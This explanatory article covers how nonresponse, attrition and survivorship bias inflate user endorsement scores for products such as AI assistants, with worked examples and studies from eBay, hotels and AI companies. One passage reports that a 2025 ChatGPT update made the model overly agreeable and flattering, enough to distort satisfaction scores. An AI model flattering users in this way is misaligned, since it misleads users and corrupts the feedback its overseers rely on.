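# Nonresponse, attrition and survivorship bias in surveys of whether users endorse a product

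## From everyone who tried the product to the people who answer

An endorsement survey asks users whether their past use of a product satisfied them, whether they regret it, or whether they would choose it again on reflection. Companies that run AI assistants, social networks and business software use such surveys. Only some of the people who tried the product reply. Some leave before the survey goes out, which is called attrition or churn, and others receive it but do not answer, which is called nonresponse. If the missing users think worse of the product than those who reply, the score will be too high. Survivorship bias is the error of treating results from the users who stayed as results for everyone who started.

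### Why companies ask

A company can log every user's clicks, hours of use and return visits, but it learns what users think only from those who agree to tell it. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (Yildiz, Safyan and Harper, 2019) gives this as the first difficulty with survey scores in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product.

Surveys are useful because behaviour often doesn't show what people think of their own use of a product. A party guest may empty a bowl of potato chips while hoping that the host will move it out of reach. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts from this example and models each user as two decision-makers. The impulsive one, "system 1", reacts to the item on the screen. With probability p the item appeals to it, and the user goes on to the next item without considering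 whether to stop. Otherwise the forward-looking "system 2" decides, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. If users had only system 2, longer sessions would mean happier users. But a rise in p can also lengthen sessions while the user gets very little out of them, so the platform can't tell from session length alone whether users are happier. In some versions of the model, engagement climbs steadily until users quit "cold turkey", and any later survey would miss them.

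Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a related split between liking and wanting in a randomized trial. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults had weekday conversations with AI models adjusted to seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Over the same weeks, participants grew sadder when conversations ended. The sadness rose faster with the relationship-seeking models, which also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future. Because liking fell while wanting grew, a count of return visits cannot show whether people came back because they liked the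 product or because they wanted it.

There is still a good case for using behavioural data. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe how the company Slingshot AI tunes its mental-health chatbot, Ash, for next-day retention, the share of users who return the next day. They chose retention over clinical questionnaires partly because the software logs it automatically, which avoids the survey burden and attrition bias that make questionnaires hard to run at scale. They also cite evidence that people who engage more with Ash improve more on a standard depression questionnaire. So a company has to choose between behavioural data, which cover every user but leave the company to guess their opinions, and a direct question, which most users never answer.

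Several AI companies have committed, at least in words, to goals that can be checked only by asking users directly. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI writes that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, though it also tracks how often they return. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, the company accepts the forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", a judgment that usage logs don't record.

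### What the questions look like

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, shows users the prompt "How is Claude doing this session?", and Anthropic's *Data usage* page describes the result as a simple product satisfaction metric. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (Bertram, Hollender and colleagues, 2025) recommends a wording common in business software: "Overall, how satisfied are you with the product?" Users choose among five options, and the score is the percentage who pick "satisfied" or "very satisfied". Some surveys measure regret instead. In the week-long study behind *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), participants rated the statement "I feel regret about my overall phone use today" every evening, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

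In *Sora 2*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a much more demanding test for the company's video app Sora. Most users, looking back on the past six months, should feel that their life is better than it would have been without the app. If they did not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would withdraw the product. According to Fortune (2025), the company also said it would "periodically poll users on their wellbeing". Sora has been unavailable since April 26, 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) that gives no reason.

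All of these are user-level surveys, which ask about someone's overall experience or attitude, rather than item-level surveys, which ask about one piece of content ("Is this post worth your time?"). *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, draws this distinction. The wordings differ most in the length of time they cover. A question about the current session goes to someone who is still using the product. A question about the past six months comes closer to a considered judgment, but unhappy users can leave during those months, before the survey reaches them.

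### Four stages of selection

An endorsement score should describe the starters, meaning everyone who began using the product in a given period, whether or not they still use it when the survey goes out. A company that only wants to know what to fix for its current customers can reasonably survey only them. But a survey of whether the product is good for people who take it up should also include someone who tried it for two weeks, regretted it and left.

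A person who tries a product appears in the survey data only if they are still using it when the survey runs, are asked, and answer. Users can drop out at each step, for different reasons.

Whether a user is still present when the survey runs depends on the product and on how long the company waits. The survey's design then affects which of these users get the question. Bertram and colleagues describe a dialog that opens after someone has worked in the application for five minutes, so a person who gives up after three will never see it. In Claude Code, users can also switch the session survey off or set the probability with which it appears, and an organization can disable it for its staff. Yildiz and colleagues cite an average response rate below 10% for online surveys. That rate depends on what the company counts as a response. Anthropic includes clicks on "Dismiss", although they do not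 show whether the user was satisfied.

### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people start using version A of an assistant. After 90 days, 6,000 would endorse their use of it if asked, and 4,000 would not. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that everyone has a settled judgment, including people who have left, and that everyone who answers does so honestly.

Ninety percent of endorsers stay, compared with 50% of other users. The company then surveys everyone who stayed, and 10% of the endorsers and 5% of the others answer.

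| Stage | Would endorse | Would not | Total | Share endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 60.0% |
| Still present at 90 days | 5,400 | 2,000 | 7,400 | 73.0% |
| Asked | 5,400 | 2,000 | 7,400 | 73.0% |
| Answered | 540 | 100 | 640 | 84.4% |

The company sees 640 replies, 540 of them favourable, and reports that 84.4% of users endorse the product. Among starters the figure is 60%.

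At the start there are 1.5 endorsers for every non-endorser. Endorsers are 1.8 times as likely to stay (90% against 50%), which raises the ratio to 2.7. They are also twice as likely to answer, which raises it to 5.4, so endorsers make up 84.4% of respondents. Because these factors multiply, two moderate differences in behaviour produce a large distortion. An endorser is 3.6 times as likely as a non-endorser to end up in the data (9% against 2.5%).

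A bigger survey would not remove this bias. With 640 replies, the usual 95% margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points either way, so the interval around 84.4% already falls well short of including the true figure. Ten times as many starters would yield 6,400 replies and a margin below one point, but the interval would still be centred on 84.4%. The response rate is also a poor guide to the bias. If both groups had answered at 5%, fewer people would have replied, but the share among respondents would have matched the 73.0% among stayers. Nonresponse bias depends on how closely response propensity, the probability that a given user answers if asked, is correlated with the user's judgment.

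The same rates make a majority test like Altman's very easy to pass if a company applies it to replies. Suppose only 2,200 of 10,000 starters would endorse a product. Of those, 1,980 stay, and 198 of them answer. Of the other 7,800, 3,900 stay, and 195 of them answer. Endorsers are then a majority of the replies, 198 to 195, even though 78% of starters would not endorse the product.

### When the score becomes a target

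So far the company has only looked at its score. The situation changes when it starts optimizing, which means using the score to select product versions, whether through model training, ranking or repeated A/B tests.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this process at scale. Meta took a language model for social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 generations, with the stated goal of raising engagement. For each generation, the team trained reward models to score possible replies by how well people were likely to receive them, then used those scores to train the chat model. In seven-day A/B tests against a baseline, seven of the eight public releases raised engagement.

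At Slingshot AI, Zhu and colleagues ran eight cycles in which AI agents rewrote the chatbot's instructions and users tried the candidates for about 48 hours. The candidate with the best next-day retention won, provided it passed checks for safety and flattery. The winners' measured gains add up to an improvement of 29.4%. But each winner had won partly by luck, and selecting by a noisy score inflates the measured gain even when nobody is trying to game it. Correcting for this reduced the improvement to 13.2%.

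Both companies selected for behaviour, but companies can select for survey answers in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues report that YouTube trains a model on the survey replies it gets, predicts how everyone else would have replied, and uses the predictions in ranking. Two platforms at their workshop used user-level satisfaction surveys to evaluate product launches. The platforms agreed that most ranking changes barely affect satisfaction. Even Facebook's large 2018 overhaul of its feed raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. A slight change in who replies could easily outweigh real effects that small.

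Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop measuring well when people use it as a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea from a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary policy, through a rewording by Keith Hoskin, to Marilyn Strathern, who popularized it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Which form occurs depends on the discrepancy between measure and goal, especially on how likely very large discrepancies are. For an endorsement survey, the goal is the share of starters who endorse their use, and the measure is the share of respondents who do. In version A the discrepancy is 24.4 points. A company that selects versions by the measure will accept one that widens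 this gap as readily as one that leads more starters to endorse their use.

### Wrong people or influenced answers

An endorsement score can mislead because the people who answer are unrepresentative, or because something has influenced their answers. OpenAI had the second problem in 2025, when an update made ChatGPT too agreeable. OpenAI writes that the model sometimes gave nice-sounding replies instead of helpful ones; the company withdrew the update and changed how it uses feedback. A user whom an assistant has flattered may sincerely report satisfaction, so the score could mislead even if everyone who tried the product answered. Influence can also lower scores. Bertram and colleagues warn that automatic pop-up requests annoy people, some of whom give bad ratings because they are angry at the interruption.

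Yildiz and colleagues used a simulation to isolate the effect of who answers. They gave two product versions identical user sentiment, made the chance of answering depend on that sentiment, and set the response rate at about 15% for one version and 9% for the other. The share of satisfied users among respondents differed by about seven percentage points between the versions. This is a composition effect, a difference in scores caused by who responds rather than by what users think of the product.

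Nonresponse, attrition and survivorship bias all arise from who answers. Better wording cannot fix them, because the people whose views are missing never read the question or never reply to it. In version A every reply is honest, and the entire gap between 60% and 84.4% comes from the 9,360 starters missing from the data.

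## Nonresponse: what silence does to the score

In version A, 73.0% of the 7,400 stayers would endorse the assistant, but 84.4% of the 640 who answer do. Nonresponse adds 11.4 percentage points to the score, on top of the 13 points from attrition. Survey statisticians write the formula for this bias in two ways. Both give 11.4 points here, but the second makes it easier to see why some surveys with very few replies are accurate and others are badly wrong.

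### Two formulas for the same bias

The first formula divides users into those who answer and those who don't. As the National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) explains, the bias depends on the nonresponse rate and on how far respondents differ from nonrespondents. For a percentage or an average, it is the product of the two:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' result − nonrespondents' result)

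In version A, 640 of 7,400 people replied, a response rate of 8.65%, so the first factor is 0.9135. Of the 6,760 nonrespondents, 4,860 (71.9%) are endorsers. Respondents are 12.5 points more favourable, so the bias is 0.9135 times 12.5, or 11.4 points. A real company could not do this calculation because it would not know the endorsement rate among nonrespondents.

This formula treats people as if each of them always answers or never does. The survey methodologist Brady West criticized that assumption in a talk that the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research (2025) summarizes in *In Insights presentation, ISR’s Brady West outlines strategies for combating nonresponse bias*. West would probably answer if someone asked him repeatedly, he said, while his mother would hang up every time. The second formula therefore gives each person a response propensity, somewhere between 0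 and 1:

bias ≈ covariance of propensity and judgment ÷ mean propensity

The covariance is the average of propensity times judgment, minus the product of their two averages. It is positive when people with favourable judgments are more likely to answer. We can check the formula on the stayers by counting an endorsement as 1 and anything else as 0, which gives a mean judgment of 0.7297. Endorsers answer with probability 0.10 and the others with probability 0.05, so the mean propensity is 0.0865. Only endorsers contribute to the average of propensity times judgment, which is 0.10 × 0.7297, or 0.0730. Subtracting 0.0865 × 0.7297 leaves a covariance of 0.00986, and dividing by 0.0865 gives 0.114, or 11.4 points. The formula is approximate only because the number of people who reply varies by chance.

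The table applies it to the same 7,400 stayers with other invented response rates.

| Endorsers who answer | Others who answer | Overall response rate | Score | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 8.65% | 84.4% | +11.4 |
| 20% | 10% | 17.30% | 84.4% | +11.4 |
| 20% | 5% | 15.95% | 91.5% | +18.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 10.00% | 73.0% | 0 |
| 5% | 10% | 6.35% | 57.4% | −15.5 |

Nonresponse bias depends on the ratio between endorsers' and non-endorsers' response propensities. Doubling both groups' response rates doubles both the covariance and the mean propensity, so the bias doesn't change. If reminders work only on endorsers, the response rate nearly doubles, but the score becomes less accurate.

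In this example only the user's judgment affects whether they answer, so propensity and judgment are perfectly correlated. Real users also ignore a survey because they are busy or because they never answer surveys. These reasons make propensities vary but don't add to the covariance if they are unrelated to what the user thinks of the product.

### Why a low response rate does not prove bias

A response rate of 8.65% makes a large bias possible but doesn't show that one exists, since the gap in the first formula may be zero. US government surveys must undergo a nonresponse analysis if their sponsors expect fewer than 80% of people to answer, according to the National Research Council.

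The best-known evidence on this comes from the survey researchers Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva. In 2008 they gathered 959 estimates whose bias they could calculate, drawn from 59 surveys. They found very little correlation between a survey's response rate and the bias in its estimates, according to Wagner's *Response Rates and Responsive Design* (2017). A survey has one response rate, but nonresponse can distort the answers to one question and barely affect the answers to another.

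Response rates are "far from irrelevant", as Brick and Tourangeau (2017) put it (quoted in Wagner), although some researchers concluded that they don't matter at all. Brick and Tourangeau's paper, *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias*, reanalyzed the same data and found that bias also differs systematically from one survey to another. When they combined each survey's biases into a single score, the scores followed response rates more closely than the separate estimates had, although the strength of the link depended on how they combined them.

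The covariance formula helps reconcile the two findings. If users have a 90% chance of answering on average, no user can be more than 1.11 times as likely to answer as the average user, because no one's chance can exceed 100%. If the average is 8.65%, some users can be more than 11 times as likely. A low response rate therefore allows much larger differences in how likely users are to answer than a high one does, but those differences bias the score only if they are related to the answers.

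How much nonresponse matters depends on the topic. The National Research Council describes a five-day survey with a 25% response rate and a longer, more rigorous one with a 50% response rate. Their results were statistically indistinguishable in 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 points in the other seven. A Belgian health survey had a higher response rate, 61.4%, but its estimate of poor health was 19% lower than that of the national census, which 96.5% of people answered.

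Volunteering is a well-documented case of serious nonresponse bias. People who volunteer also answer surveys more often, so surveys with lower response rates tend to include too many volunteers. This overrepresentation probably grew as response rates fell, which would explain why surveys did not show volunteering declining along with other measures of community life. The Pew Research Center found a similar error in phone polls, which overstate the share of adults who took part in a sports or recreation organization in the past year by about 16 points. Low response does not cause comparable bias in measures of partisanship or religious affiliation.

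An endorsement question is more like a question about volunteering than one about religion, because answering the survey is itself a small unpaid favour, in this case to the company that made the product. Users' opinions of the product can easily affect whether they feel like responding. So there is reason to expect a correlation between users' judgment of the product and their propensity to respond, but not to assume its size or even its direction.

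### What silence conceals on eBay

*The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) is the most thorough study of nonresponse in a commercial rating system, and it draws on eBay's internal records. After a purchase on eBay, the buyer can rate the seller as positive, neutral or negative, or leave no rating. About 65% of buyers leave a rating, a far higher response rate than most product surveys get.

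Nosko and Tadelis took a 10% random sample of people who opened a US eBay account in 2011 and bought something within 30 days. They followed these 935,326 buyers until the end of May 2014, through more than 15 million purchases from 1.85 million sellers. eBay displayed each seller's "percent positive", the share of ratings received that were positive. It averaged 99.3%, with a median of 100%. A score of 98%, which looks excellent, put a seller in the bottom tenth.

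Other records show that many purchases went wrong without this being reflected in the ratings. Of more than 44 million US purchases in October 2011, only 0.39% drew a negative rating, yet buyers opened a formal dispute over more than 1%, even though a dispute takes much more effort. The two rates are not fully comparable, since only a dispute can win the buyer a refund. But buyers also used language that implied a bad experience in over 3.3% of the messages they sent to sellers after a purchase.

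Nosko and Tadelis suspected that silence was a sign of a poor experience, and they tested this with a new measure, "effective percent positive". It divides a seller's positive ratings by all the seller's transactions, including those that drew no rating. In their example, two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, so both display a score of 99%. Seller A made 120 sales, 20 of which drew no rating, and seller B made 150, of which 50 drew none. Effective percent positive is 82.5% for A and 66% for B. Buyers could not calculate this measure because eBay did not show how many sales a seller had made.

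Across the data the new measure averaged 64%, against 99.3% for the old one. The low average mostly reflects how many buyers don't leave a rating, since a 65% response rate multiplied by 99.3% already gives 64.5%. It doesn't mean that 36% of buyers were unhappy. In version A, the same calculation would give 7.3% (540 favourable replies divided by 7,400 stayers), which is useless as an estimate of how many users endorse the product. The measure is useful for comparing sellers. If buyers of similar goods on the same website leave no rating more often after dealing with one seller than with another, the difference may reflect something about the sellers.

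Purchases from sellers with a higher effective percent positive were less likely to end in a dispute, a negative rating or a low score on eBay's more detailed ratings. Buyers who dealt with a seller in the top quarter by this measure were about 4 percentage points more likely to buy on eBay again within 180 days than buyers who dealt with one in the bottom quarter. The displayed rating did not predict whether buyers returned in the same way. After Nosko and Tadelis allowed for silence, buyers who had chosen sellers with a perfect 100% were slightly less likely to come back, perhaps because wary newcomers pick such sellers.

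Experience made a large difference to how many buyers returned.

| Buyer's purchases so far | Purchases followed by another within 180 days |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 66.2% |
| 6–9 | 87.4% |
| 10–19 | 92.6% |
| 20–29 | 95.4% |
| 30–49 | 96.8% |
| 50–99 | 98.0% |
| 100 or more | 99.3% |

These percentages count purchases, so a frequent buyer appears in them many times. Overall, buyers followed 91% of purchases with another within 180 days, although 38% of the buyers in the sample bought only once. People who disliked the site had left by the later rows, and those who remained had learned what to expect. A bad seller did the most damage early on, because the link between a seller's effective percent positive and the buyer's return was strongest at the third purchase and very weak after the thousandth.

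Buyers choose their sellers, so these patterns alone can't show that better sellers cause people to return. Nosko and Tadelis therefore ran an experiment. From December 14, 2011 to January 2, 2012, eBay moved sellers with a high effective percent positive nearer the top of search results for 10% of its US traffic. Nosko and Tadelis compared about 1.26 million users who saw the new ranking with 11.5 million who saw the usual one, including those who bought nothing.

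The average effective percent positive of the sellers people bought from rose slightly, from 61.57% to 62.27%. Within the next 180 days, 61.85% of the users with the new ranking bought again, compared with 61.55% of the others. Controlling for users' earlier purchases and searches reduced this difference from 0.3 to 0.1 points, but it remained statistically significant. Without these controls, the difference was 0.25 points among people with four or fewer past purchases and close to zero among those with 60 or more. The new ranking did not make people less likely to buy from eBay during the experiment.

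The effect was only a tenth of a point, but it came from a change in seller quality of less than one point. The experiment shows that silence carried information that the displayed ratings had lost, and that eBay could use it to improve buyers' outcomes. However, buyers can come back without endorsing their past use, and the experiment did not ask anyone for their judgment.

### Thumbs and unfinished surveys

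Users of AI assistants give feedback much less often than eBay buyers. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a programming assistant inside Google that shows a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button beside each response. Over nine weeks, the 372 developers they sampled had 6,300 conversations with it, totaling about 36,000 turns. The developers clicked one of the buttons on about 200 turns, or 0.6%, and those clicks came from 2% of conversations.

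When developers rate so few turns, a small difference in how often they rate good and bad ones can distort the score. Suppose that 80% of turns satisfy the developer, who rates 0.5% of those turns and 1% of the unsatisfactory ones. The overall rating rate is then 0.6%, as at Google. Out of 36,000 turns, 144 would get a thumbs up and 72 a thumbs down, for a score of 67%. The half-point difference in rating rates has put the score 13 points below the true 80%. These figures are invented, and developers could in fact rate satisfactory turns more often than unsatisfactory ones.

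Nam and colleagues inferred the missing opinions from developers' follow-up prompts, using a language model to classify each one as positive, negative or neutral. The model detected negative sentiment in about 7% of turns and positive sentiment in about 1%, together more than 13 times the number with a thumb rating. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, their labels agreed with the model's 75% of the time. This method doesn't depend on users agreeing to answer anything, but it also has a selection problem. Developers have to type something to correct a wrong answer, but can continue working without comment when the answer is right. The excess of complaints therefore doesn't mean that most of the developers were dissatisfied.

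The study also excluded anyone who had made ten or fewer requests, a threshold near the median, so both measures omit the lightest users. Even among the rest, those who did not return in the following four weeks had tended to write more negative prompts, though the correlation was weak (0.15).

People who start a survey but don't finish it offer another way to learn about nonrespondents. If they are partway between respondents and nonrespondents, their answers may hint at what people who never responded think. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) compared people who finished their survey of AI chat assistant users with people who gave up partway. They recruited participants mainly through Reddit and professional networks. In the main wave, 129 people finished the survey and 108 completed only part of it. Among those who finished, 81.4% used the assistants daily, compared with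 28.7% of those who did not.

Satisfaction with ChatGPT did not differ significantly between the 119 full completers who rated it (mean 3.83 out of 5) and the 20 partial completers who did (mean 3.50, p = 0.301). Awan and colleagues took this to suggest that incomplete answers had not distorted their main findings, but warned that the comparison had little statistical power. The low power deserves more weight than that interpretation. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, which is typical of a five-point scale, samples of this size would detect a true difference of a third of a point only about a quarter of the time. The 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly 0.1 points in favour of the partial completers to 0.8 in favour of the full completers. All 139 people had at least opened the survey and rated a product, and those who scrolled past the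 link may differ from both groups.

### Do unhappy users stay silent?

Version A assumes that unhappy users are less likely to respond, and eBay's records fit that assumption. Nosko and Tadelis point to the risks of complaining there. Ratings are not anonymous, and until 2008 a seller could answer a negative rating with a negative rating of the buyer. Sellers have harassed buyers over bad ratings, and one sued. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) also conclude from eBay's data that buyers are more inclined to leave a rating after a good experience. Google has likewise found that satisfied users are more likely to answer its surveys.

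But Hui and colleagues also identify a motive that could make unhappy buyers rate more often. In their model, the chance that a buyer leaves a rating starts from a baseline willingness, which can be lower after a bad experience, and rises with how much the buyer has just learned about the seller. Suppose a buyer is 90% sure that a seller is good, and that good sellers satisfy buyers 90% of the time and poor ones 50%. By Bayes' rule, a good experience raises the buyer's confidence to 94%, while a bad one lowers it to 64%. The bad experience shifts the buyer's confidence about six times as much, so this motive alone would make unhappy buyers rate more often. On eBay, the reluctance to criticize outweighs this motive, but it may not where criticism carries no risk.

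For *The polarity of online reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) collected more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. Most ratings were at the top of the scale, with some at the bottom and few in between. According to Columbia Business School, the researchers found that people with favourable opinions were much more likely to post than people with negative or moderate ones. The pattern of ratings can't establish this by itself, since most customers may really have been pleased. Researchers also need to know what people thought when they did not post.

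Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, used data on 389,789 hotel guests who had all privately rated their stay from 1 to 10 in a satisfaction survey. At the end of the survey, the hotel group invited a random quarter of them to post a public review on its website. The others could still post one there on their own initiative.

Among guests who were not invited to write a review, the very unhappy were the most likely to write one. Guests with a private rating of 4 or lower made up 5% of this group but 10% of its reviewers. Karaman's estimates imply that about 1.5% of uninvited guests who gave a 1 wrote a review, compared with 0.6% of those who gave a 10 and 0.2% of those who gave a 7. With an invitation, these figures rose to about 59%, 60% and 37%, so the very unhappy were about as likely to write as the very happy, and guests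 with moderate opinions were still the least likely. Guests who gave a 10 made up 35% of those invited and wrote 43% of the group's reviews.

Both sets of public reviews overstated the average private rating by about the same amount, even though very unhappy guests were overrepresented. Guests who gave a 10 also wrote more than average, and they far outnumbered the very unhappy guests. People who wrote unprompted could see the hotel's existing average rating and tended to move their own towards it, which affects the answers people give rather than who answers.

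Only about 2% of guests answered the satisfaction survey, which seriously limits the study's use here. Karaman can show which of those guests later wrote a review, but not how the other 98% felt about their stay.

People with moderate opinions may be quiet simply because they forget. In *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019) model customers who each day write a review, put it off, or lose interest for good. Suppose every customer still interested has a 5% chance of writing on any given day. Of those who don't write that day, 10% of customers with extreme experiences and 40% of those with moderate ones lose interest. About 34% of the extreme customers will eventually write, but only 12% of the moderate ones, even though both groups were equally willing on the first day. A reminder should then bring back more of the moderate customers. Brandes and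 colleagues ran an experiment with a European travel website, varying the day on which a reminder went out. Among customers at the same point after their trip, extreme reviews were 10% less common for those who had already received the reminder than for those who had not.

Bayerl et al. (2025), in *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews*, found that people more prone to write negative reviews are more active at weekends, and that requests sent at weekends collect more negative reviews.

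Whether unhappy people stay silent or speak up depends on the setting. They are most likely to stay silent where criticizing could hurt them, as on eBay, where the seller can see who left the feedback. Very unhappy people are overrepresented where feedback is unprompted and takes effort to write, because anger gives them a reason to make the effort. A private prompt with a one-click answer resembles neither situation. The closest evidence is from the invited hotel guests, who answered more often if they felt strongly in either direction.

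If people with strong opinions are more likely to answer, the direction of the bias depends on which side feels more strongly. Suppose that among the 7,400 stayers, 12% of people with strong opinions answer and 6% of people with mild ones do. Of the 5,400 endorsers, 2,400 feel strongly. If only 400 of the 2,000 non-endorsers do, the score is 76.5%, a little above the true 73.0%. If 1,600 of them do, it is 68.4%. In both cases the response rate is between 8% and 10%, and the company can't tell from the replies how many people with mild opinions are missing on each side.

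Negative bias from nonresponse can also hide positive bias from attrition. In the last row of the first table, non-endorsers answer twice as often as endorsers, and the score is 57.4%. That is close to the 60% of all starters who would endorse version A, but only by chance, because attrition raised the share by 13.0 points and nonresponse then lowered it by 15.5. If the company got answers from every stayer, its score would rise to 73.0%, further from the figure for starters. It would still be missing many of its angriest users, who may have quit before the survey.

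## Attrition and survivorship: users who leave before they are asked

Version A's response rate of 8.65% is based on the 7,400 people who were asked, so it excludes the 2,600 who started using the product but left within 90 days. A company can count unanswered requests in its survey records, but those records don't include people it never asked.

Even if every remaining user responded, the score would be 73.0%, 13 points above the figure for all starters. The error arises because the survey misses the users who left, of whom only 600 (23.1%) would endorse the product. The first formula for nonresponse bias also gives this error if the share of starters who left replaces the nonresponse rate: 0.26 × (73.0 − 23.1) = 13.0 points.

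The response rate can rise as attrition gets worse. Suppose the company waits a few more months, and 1,000 of the remaining 2,000 non-endorsers leave while every endorser stays. If endorsers and non-endorsers each reply at the same rate as before, 590 of the 6,400 remaining users reply. The response rate rises from 8.65% to 9.2% and the score from 84.4% to 91.5%, although nobody has changed their mind.

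Whether a user who has left counts as attrition or nonresponse depends partly on how the company asks. A question inside an app can't reach someone who no longer opens it. An email can, and a former user who ignores it is counted in the response rate as a nonrespondent. The company also has to decide when an inactive user has left. Someone who uses an assistant for their tax return every April will look in July as if they have left.

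### How many people leave

One bad experience may be enough to make a user leave. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a Gartner survey of 3,566 customers, in which only 27% said they would be willing to try a customer service chatbot again after a negative experience. Suppose 1,000 people use such a chatbot, it fails 200 of them, and the other 800 all return. If 27% of the 200 also return, 854 people use the chatbot a second time, and 93.7% of them had a good first experience, compared with 80% of the original 1,000. Customers may be more forgiving than they say, since the survey measured what they expected to do rather than what they did.

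People who leave early also account for very little of a product's usage data. *WaLLM* (2025) describes a general-purpose AI assistant on WhatsApp that 96 people used in 3,966 sessions. Of these people, 18% (about 17) had only one session, while 8% had more than 100 each. The one-time users therefore account for about 0.4% of all sessions, so a company that asked its question in randomly chosen sessions would almost never reach them.

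In *The Law of Attrition* (2005), Gunther Eysenbach observed that in any trial of an online health tool, a substantial proportion of participants drop out or stop using the tool. He called it "nonusage attrition" when people stop using the tool and "dropout attrition" when they leave the study, for example by no longer filling in its questionnaires. The distinction matters for endorsement surveys because someone who has abandoned an app may still answer a survey about it, and a daily user may ignore the survey.

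*Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) examined 93 popular apps outside trials and found a median 30-day retention rate of 3.3%. At that rate, only 330 of every 10,000 people who started using an app would be left to survey after a month. Trials lose far fewer participants. *Dropout rates in clinical trials of smartphone apps for depressive symptoms* (Torous and colleagues, 2020) found an average dropout rate of 26.2%. The estimate rose to 47.8% when adjusted for publication bias, a form of survivorship bias in which some studies are missing from the record because their results were never published.

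### Surveys that admit only current users

Some surveys exclude early leavers by design. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, an AI companion app. Participants had to have used it for more than a month. Three percent reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts.

Even if the sample is unrepresentative, those 30 or so accounts suggest that a companion app can help some people in a crisis. But a student who found the app useless or upsetting in the first week and deleted it could not take part, so 3% is not the chance that a student who downloads Replika will benefit in this way. The survey would have missed harm to such students as well as lack of benefit.

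Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab surveyed about 4,000 ChatGPT users on their behaviour with the chatbot, as the lab notes in *OpenAI says ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*. A survey of users can compare frequent users with occasional ones, but it can't show how many people became lonelier, blamed the chatbot and stopped using it. If many did, frequent users as a group will look less lonely than if those people had stayed.

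A company that invites a random sample of its users can still lose the least committed ones when it cleans the data. For the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers about AI and work to respondents' usage records. It left out anyone with fewer than five sessions over a few weeks, because so few sessions give a noisy picture of how a person works. About 9,700 respondents remained. Anthropic acknowledges this filter and possible selection in who completed the survey.

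The people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about what AI would do for their pay, job security and sense of meaning. Delegating may make people optimistic, or optimists may delegate more. Some people may also have delegated a lot, disliked the results and cut back to a session or two, which would remove them from the sample. The survey had no question about whether people endorsed their use of Claude, but losing such users would also bias a survey that had one.

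### Why long-standing users do better

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), from the March 2026 edition of the Economic Index, is a clear example of the problem. It used conversations from February 5 to 12 to compare users who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. Claude, rather than the user, judged whether each conversation was successful.

Long-standing users had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users in their conversations with Claude. They also used Claude more for work and for tasks that require more education, so the difference might have come from the tasks they chose. When Anthropic compared users within the same narrow type of task, such as corporate financial analysis, the gap shrank to about 3 points. When it also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country, the gap was about 4 points.

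Long-time users may do better with Claude than new users because they have improved with practice. People who signed up early may also be different, for instance more technical, and may have done just as well in their first week. Or people for whom Claude worked badly may have left, which would raise the average among the rest even if nobody improved. Anthropic raises all three possibilities, names the last as survivorship bias, and notes that it does not observe people who signed up a year ago and no longer use Claude.

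Attrition alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose that half of all new users succeed in 75% of their conversations and the other half in 55%, for an average of 65%. If 90% of the more successful group but only 30% of the less successful group remain after six months, the average among those who remain is 70%, or 5 points higher. With version A's retention rates of 90% and 50%, the gap would be 2.9 points. These figures are invented, and they assume that everyone has the same number of conversations and that users don't improve with experience.

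As Anthropic argues, its controls rule out simple alternatives, such as long-standing users bringing different kinds of tasks, but they don't rule out survivorship bias. People who get good results using Claude for financial analysis are more likely than others to still be using it for that six months later. Comparing users within a task doesn't remove this selection.

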